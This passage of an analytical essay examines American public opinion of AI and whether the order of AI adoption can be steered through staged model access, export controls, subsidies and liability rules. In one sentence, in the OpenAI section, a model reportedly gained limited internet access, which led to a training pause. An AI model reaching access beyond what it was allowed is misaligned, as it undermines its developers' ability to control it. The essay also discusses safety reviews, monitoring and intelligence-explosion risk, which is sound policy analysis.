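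| June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | AI's impact on the United States over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June 22–28 | 3,488 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | Pew Research Center |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's June survey, but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than its strength. All five surveys used random samples. Roser left out polls that anyone can join because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% did.

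Pew's latest survey, of 5,273 adults in October 2026, suggests that opinion of AI is still getting worse. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp rises, led by young adults, in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and schools. More people also think AI is moving too fast, a view that 64% held in an AP-NORC poll that month (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

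### Medicine, hiring and companionship

Annenberg asked people about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more expected good than harm (57% to 16%). Expectations were worst for privacy, where 6% expected good and 69% expected harm. They were also strongly negative for children's safety online and jobs, but only mildly negative for education and government services.

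Opinion varies just as much within medicine. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 78% of adults are open to AI translating for a patient, though most of them want a person to review the result. For insurance claims, 46% want AI to have no part in the decision, and only 5% would let it decide alone. Six in ten are uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

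Utah is testing the use of AI to renew prescriptions. Yam and colleagues found that 86% of upper-income adults are open to this, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Utah's program is meant for people who struggle to see a doctor, many of whom are probably poor, so its intended users may be less open to it.

Using AI in hiring is less popular than most medical uses. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 71% of adults opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% were in favour. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, but opinion may not have softened much since. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans fell for driving, medical advice and financial advice, but not for hiring recommendations.

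Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of people say they use AI for companionship and 10% for emotional support, though some users may be too embarrassed to admit it. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better.

### Who gains, and who has a choice

People like AI that translates for patients but dislike AI that rejects insurance claims, perhaps because translation directly helps the patient, while cheap rejections help the insurer. However, a wrong decision on a claim can also cost a patient thousands of dollars, so the surveys can't show how much of the dislike comes from who benefits and how much from fear of a mistake.

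People probably also accept AI more readily when they can choose whether to use it. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they take them voluntarily, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed people directly in 1978, and *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* also found more tolerance for voluntary risks, but familiarity and a feeling of control mattered too. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, but a job applicant can't choose how an employer sorts applications, and a pedestrian can't opt out of sharing the street with driverless cars.

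People may also object more when they can tell who is being harmed, such as the teenagers in the lawsuits over chatbots. Young adults have reason to see themselves as a harmed group, since they constantly hear that AI will take entry-level jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. This could explain their growing concern about AI in general, but so could their worries about schools and the environment.

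### Does using AI make people like it?

Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 answers to a sample of each person's sessions. The people who most often handed over a task with little further input were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year, including their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job.

This doesn't show that delegating made them optimistic. Suppose half of users are optimists, half are pessimists, and using AI never changes anyone's mind. If 60% of the optimists and 30% of the pessimists delegate a lot, 67% of the heavy delegators will be optimists, compared with 36% of everyone else. Anthropic found that the pattern held among people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, but acknowledges that it can't rule out self-selection. The sample also left out people who disliked Claude enough to stop using it.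 Only 12% of those in the sample were women, and about 30% had computing jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

The general public shows a similar pattern. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education, income, party and other characteristics, but not for enthusiasm about AI. Annenberg also has some evidence over time that is less encouraging for AI companies, since how much people used AI at first did not predict whether they later opposed a local data centre.

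Changes over time don't show whether using AI makes people view it more favourably either. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, though Pew changed its question. If new users had become as favourable as existing ones, negative opinion should have fallen by about 3 points, based on Annenberg's figures. Instead, Pew's measure of concern rose from 51% to 52%. Bad news about AI could easily have hidden an effect that small.

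An experiment can deal with self-selection by randomly assigning access to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave about 450 professionals writing tasks and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. Access made people more satisfied with the work, and both more excited and more worried about automation. The tasks were short and the model is now old, so months of use might have a different effect. But the result suggests why use could rise without opinion improving, since a person who finds that AI writes well learns both that it is useful and that it might replace them.

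### Do job losses breed opposition?

Fear of losing jobs to AI is widespread. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a January 2026 Ipsos survey, 72% wanted the government to act to prevent such losses, up from 43% in April 2023, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

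The evidence of actual job losses is mixed and mostly concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of the study, from 2025, used payroll records and compared jobs within the same firm, so a bad year at certain companies can't alone explain the gap.

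*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Both findings can be true because lower hiring reduces headcount slowly. If a firm normally replaces 15% of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a tenth, it will be only 1.5% smaller after a year.

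Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak economy. The timing of the French result is also reason for caution, because interest rates were rising in late 2022, and even in September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI could hardly have caused much of the early decline, though it may explain more of the later one.

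Few firms report that AI has changed their total employment. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Even the American result for young workers would be hard to see in such figures. If 2% of all workers are young people in highly exposed jobs, a 19% fall in their number would reduce total employment by only 0.4%. A firm that stops hiring graduates may also not attribute this to AI.

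Actual job losses don't explain the current opposition well, because concern jumped in 2023, before AI could have cost many people their jobs. Expected losses explain it better. Large losses might still change politics without turning people against AI. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that the Republican presidential candidate did better in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. The campaign was mostly about trade and immigration, so people who lose work to a machine may blame something else.

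### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are a common warning about how badly a first use can go. From 1996, companies sold farmers soybeans that survived weedkiller and maize that killed insects. Farmers saved money and effort, but shoppers got food that was at best slightly cheaper. According to one popular explanation, Europeans rejected GM food because they saw only its risks.

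Some evidence from genetic modification suggests that public acceptance of a technology depends on how it is used. Diabetics accepted insulin from modified bacteria in the 1980s, and cheese makers adopted an enzyme from modified microbes in the 1990s, without much protest. Some people will also accept a genetically modified product if it is cheaper. In *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) tested French shoppers with real purchases and found that 35% refused GM food at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and the rest needed no discount.

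But one of the first GM foods in British shops did help consumers. In 1996 two supermarket chains began to sell a clearly labelled tomato purée that cost less than the ordinary kind. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans before the supermarkets dropped it in 1999, at the height of the backlash against GM food. The purée's early popularity didn't protect the technology from the unpopular products that followed.

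The explanation also doesn't account for the difference between Europe and the United States, because American shoppers gained just as little from the same crops. Britain's crisis over "mad cow disease" is a better explanation. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people through beef. American soybeans arrived later that year with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't choose between them. After the beef crisis, they also had little reason to trust officials who said the soybeans were safe. *Worlds Apart?* (Gaskell et al., 1999) found that Americans had more confidence in their regulators. Commercial interests probably mattered too, since European pesticide makers stood to lose sales to GM seeds, most of which came from American companies.

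Americans may also have accepted GM food partly because they didn't notice it. In a 2018 Pew survey, about half of adults thought GM food was worse for their health, but the United States did not require labels until 2022, so they rarely had to act on that belief. The same could happen with AI in the back offices of banks and hospitals, where customers may never learn about it. Such acceptance might disappear quickly after a scandal.

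### Data centres and the 2026 elections

Data centres, warehouses of computers that may each use as much electricity as a small city, are hard to overlook. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans opposed one locally in March 2026, 48% of them strongly. The same survey found far less opposition to nuclear power plants, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). An Annenberg survey at about the same time found only 49% opposed, largely because it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea. By summer its figure had risen to 61%. Opposition was almost as high among heavy users of AI (60%) as among people who never used it (64%).

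People who live near data centres get the noise and the power lines, while most of the benefits go to AI companies and users elsewhere. If people care about who gains and who has a choice, we would expect these neighbours to object.

Data centres, which some people blame for higher electricity bills, can raise bills where power is scarce and lower them where there is capacity to spare. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the power grid across 13 mostly eastern states, estimated that existing and planned data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew more, because the grid's fixed costs were spread across more demand.

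In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have many data centres, with candidates who took a hard line against them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that campaign groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Some commentators saw the result as a judgement on data centres. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, concluded that people hate them, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters called them a top issue.

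The exit polls don't support such a strong conclusion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) reports that three-quarters of voters described the economy as poor or not good, which would normally hurt the president's party whatever its position on AI.

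Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but this could have happened even if the issue changed nobody's vote. If Democrats won by 52% to 48%, and 85% of their voters and 60% of Republican voters opposed data centres, then 73% of all voters would be opposed, and about 61% of those opponents would have voted Democratic. In fact, most Republicans told CBS News that they didn't want a data centre nearby, and they still mostly voted Republican.

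Votes on the data centres themselves are better evidence. Mansoor reports that voters backed local measures to block them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside such measures and a few local races. Even these results are about land, water and electricity more than AI, and someone who votes against a data centre may still use ChatGPT.

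## Can the order be changed on purpose, and would that help?

Developers and governments can decide who gets a new AI model first, and they did so several times in 2026. Changing which activity AI transforms first is much harder, partly because a developer can use a model in its own research while everybody else waits. Forethought's December 2025 essay makes the fullest case for trying.

### Forethought's three paths

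Forethought describes three paths AI could take, as illustrations rather than forecasts. It is more confident that the order matters than about which order is likely.

| | Sudden intelligence explosion | Fast-growing economy first | Better collective reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens first | AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion | AI does longer and longer tasks in many sectors, and research speeds up but still needs people | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate |
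| The world when AGI arrives | Much like today's, with similar institutions | Richer, but with many people out of work and AI a major political issue | Better at understanding its situation, unless the AI has misled people |
| What to prepare now | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown | Rules for AI agents, and plans in case governments can't keep up with companies | Ways to measure which AI tools are trustworthy, and plans for ambitious cooperation |

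Early changes alter later choices because they affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools are available. One example is a plan for the leading countries to slow AI development together. On the sudden path, today's governments would have to agree on it quickly and with little public pressure. After years of mass layoffs, there might be much more political will, but governments might also have lost influence over AI companies. If AI had already made forecasts more reliable and agreements easier to check, the countries might find it easier to trust each other.

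Forethought thinks people can influence the order by choosing which technologies to fund and which to adopt quickly. It considers the sudden path unusually dangerous, since people would face AI far more capable than themselves without other new tools to help them. It therefore suggests speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, and generally wants better collective reasoning to come early.

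People could also try to make the first transformation go well instead of changing the order. Only people today can work on the first transformation, whereas later researchers can work on later ones, when more people will be paying attention and AI may do much of the work. The near future is also easier to predict. But early changes may be small, and some later ones need long preparation, so Forethought doesn't conclude that it's always best to work on the earliest change.

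Putting better reasoning first could make the intelligence explosion happen sooner. Today's models are much better at programming than at judging research ideas, and their weaker judgment is one of the main obstacles to automating AI research. A model that was much better at weighing evidence might let a developer automate the rest of that research. The risk seems smaller for products that use existing models, such as a service that checks claims in news articles, than for training that improves a model's judgment in general.

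### Differential technology development

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the idea that researchers now call differential technology development. He argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a much earlier example, the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

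The approach can reduce risk even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology for good. Suppose the technology brings a 2% chance of disaster each year until a defence exists. The total risk is nearly 10% if the defence arrives five years after the technology, and zero if it arrives first. Delaying both by five years would leave the five-year gap between them, and therefore the total risk, unchanged.

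Finding and fixing software flaws is a good example of an AI use worth speeding up. The same AI system can help a hospital close a security hole or help a criminal break in through it, so it matters who finds the hole first. A fix also keeps working after attackers get the same AI. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* advertises a system that writes and checks fixes in minutes instead of weeks.

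How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a program, and defenders fix 50 a day. With a 13-day head start, they would fix 650 before attackers got the model. A cloud service could install those fixes at once. A hospital that updates its equipment every two months might have installed none of them, and the published fixes could show attackers where the flaws are.

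### Who got the newest models first in 2026?

Anthropic at first considered its Mythos class of models too dangerous for general release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). It gave them only to trusted partners. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put the number of partners at roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June. That month, Anthropic also began selling a public version called Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

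Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos at the same price. On a test of scientific research in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so Fable's safeguards hinder an ordinary scientist very little. They might hinder a virologist much more, because legitimate work on viruses looks more like the work the safeguards are meant to block.

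Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on October 28, 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that access opened on November 10 to paying developers, businesses and subscribers on a plan that starts at $100 a month. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the purpose of giving defenders early access is to let governments, hospitals and telephone companies build better defences before new threats arrive.

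Carbon was clearly suited to the job. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reports that it scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities. Google's Chrome team found it more than ten times better at writing high-quality fixes than a large model from another developer. These results measure what Carbon can do, but the value of the 13-day head start depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders fixed in that time. Google widened access the day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. That may be a coincidence, but companies lose the most from holding back a product when a rival launches its own.

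OpenAI's changes began inside the company. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes them to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access. The rules that followed, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

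These reviews can be expensive to support. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI also wants a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, before it continues a major training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but a successful release can't show whether a review was strict. A better test will be whether a review ever delays a model that OpenAI badly wants to use.

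The three companies' reasons imply different lengths of delay. Google's head start for defenders is meant to be temporary. Anthropic's restriction has no obvious end, because Mythos remains dangerous if misused, however long defenders have had it. OpenAI repeats its reviews with each new model.

Only OpenAI's reviews directly limit a developer's own use of a model. Staged access for outsiders can even make Forethought's sudden path more likely, because the developer keeps using the model while others wait. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 13-day delay gives the developer's staff a model with a time horizon about 9% longer than that of the public's best model, while a six-month delay makes it about three times as long.

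### Eighteen days of export controls

Governments can restrict a model after its release. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The government was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards.

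Anthropic evidently couldn't sort its users by nationality in time. It shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On June 26, the government let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos again. There were about 100 of these organisations, according to press reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

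The restriction seems to have worked as a way to get concessions. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The restriction worked less well as a way to choose who should have AI first. American defenders went two weeks without one of the best tools for their work, and foreign defenders went longer, although criminals are just as likely to attack a hospital in Toronto as one in Chicago.

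### Purchases, subsidies and liability

Government purchasing gave microchips an early start, when the US government was almost the only customer. It has much less influence over AI, because military contracts bring in only a tiny part of developers' revenue. When OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a military supplier, the change did not affect when the military got AI. A government would have more influence if it bought something few others will pay for, such as security checks of the free software that hospitals and water companies depend on.

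Legislatures control **subsidies**, and good evidence shows that these can change which technology a sector adopts and when. A 2009 American law paid hospitals to use electronic health records. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that qualified for the money with those that didn't. Among qualifying hospitals, the share with such records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among the others, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The subsidy therefore seems to have added about 8 points a year, though it could not guarantee that the records would save hospitals money.

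Prizes can aim a subsidy more narrowly. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws, with about $30 million in prizes. In the 2025 final, the systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 61%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Commercial developers soon built stronger systems, so the contest may have brought this use forward only slightly, but it cost very little.

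Courts and legislatures set **liability rules**, which can speed up adoption as well as slow it down. In the earlier invented prescribing example, an undetected mistake costs $50,000 and the clinic loses $18 per decision by using AI. If a law capped the clinic's liability at $200, the clinic would gain about $7 per decision, even though the AI was no safer. In 1957, Congress capped damages from a nuclear accident at $560 million, most of it covered by the government, because companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit. Power stations followed, but the Navy's development work and the manufacturers' fixed prices make it hard to tell how much the cap contributed. The main disputes over AI liability are too recent to show any effect on the order of adoption.

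### Could the attempt fail or backfire?

Forecasts of the order have been poor. The AI Futures Project, for example, had to shorten its forecasts sharply within three months in 2026. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* gives the older example of an optimistic 1991 paper, which argued that hypertext, the linked documents that the web later made familiar, could be valuable even if only a tiny fraction of the population used it.

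A policy based on an unreliable forecast can still be worthwhile if being wrong does little harm. Suppose speeding up a use brings a benefit of 10 if the forecast is right and wastes 2 if it is wrong. Speeding it up is worthwhile as long as the forecast has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Fixing software passes this test easily because it is useful on all three of Forethought's paths. Holding back a sector for years is much harder to justify, since people would lose the benefits for nothing if the forecast were wrong.

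It is also hard to speed up one use of a general-purpose model without speeding up the rest. A model that is better at finding security flaws is usually better at programming, and so at AI research. Fable and Mythos show that a developer can separate some uses after training, but the separation depends on how well the safeguards work. Work outside the model is easier to aim at one sector. Connecting AI to a hospital's records, training the hospital's staff and agreeing on who is liable for mistakes would help hospitals without doing much for AI research.

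Restrictions favour organisations that the developer or government already knows. A large bank has staff who can apply for Mythos, but a volunteer who maintains a free program used by millions of companies may never hear about it. The developer has the best access, and eWeek reports that Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to make parts of their protein design work about ten times faster. Open applications reduce the unfairness somewhat, and a 13-day wait does little harm to those left out. A year's wait could delay a useful drug, so longer restrictions need a stronger justification.

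Competition limits how long any company can hold back a model. When Google restricted Carbon, the model scored 59 on a broad index of AI ability, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so customers who couldn't get Carbon could find something nearly as good. Specialised models have close rivals too. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Google's cybersecurity model beat one of Anthropic's Mythos models at spotting vulnerabilities. But Google restricted that model to selected defenders, a policy much like Anthropic's. The US government likewise asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners around the time it restricted Anthropic's models.

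Shared rules would make it easier for each company to wait. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI passed an agreed level of ability. OpenAI is right that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, but the proposal doesn't yet give the levels or explain how to pass the checks. Any version would also have to cover developers whose models anyone can download, because restricting Mythos will no longer protect anyone once one of those models can do what Mythos does.

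### Should people concentrate on the sudden path?

Forethought considers two arguments for giving the sudden path nearly all the attention, even if early uses affect later ones. First, AI may advance too quickly for other uses to change much before AGI arrives. Second, extra effort may count for more on the sudden path, because the stakes are extreme, few other people would be preparing for it, and the world would still look much as it does now, which makes planning easier.

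Forethought finds neither argument convincing. It replies that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so weaker AI systems should change a lot before stronger ones arrive. People can also adopt these systems quickly through products they already use, as they did with spam filters in email. Forethought sees opportunities for extra effort to help on the other paths too, and finds many of the proposals for the sudden path underwhelming, though it admits that this last judgement is subjective.

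If the sudden path has a 30% chance, an hour of work on it is the better choice only if it would be more than 2.3 times as useful as an hour spent preparing for the other paths, assuming each kind of work helps only on its own path. People who think AI research will be automated in 2027 would put the chance higher, so the work would need a smaller advantage to justify choosing it.

Events since December 2025 support both sides. AI research at Anthropic has sped up more than most forecasters expected, which makes an intelligence explosion more plausible. But about a quarter of American firms now use AI, and disputes over chatbots and data centres have reached courts and elections, so an explosion in 2027 would come after AI had already had noticeable effects on society.

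If AI research is about to speed up dramatically, some of these measures would also be too slow. The hospital subsidies took years to work, and new liability rules may need years of court cases. A developer can almost immediately start requiring a review before its staff use a model, and the US government imposed and lifted its export controls within three weeks. These two measures could still make a difference, but only the review is aimed at the developer's own use of AI.
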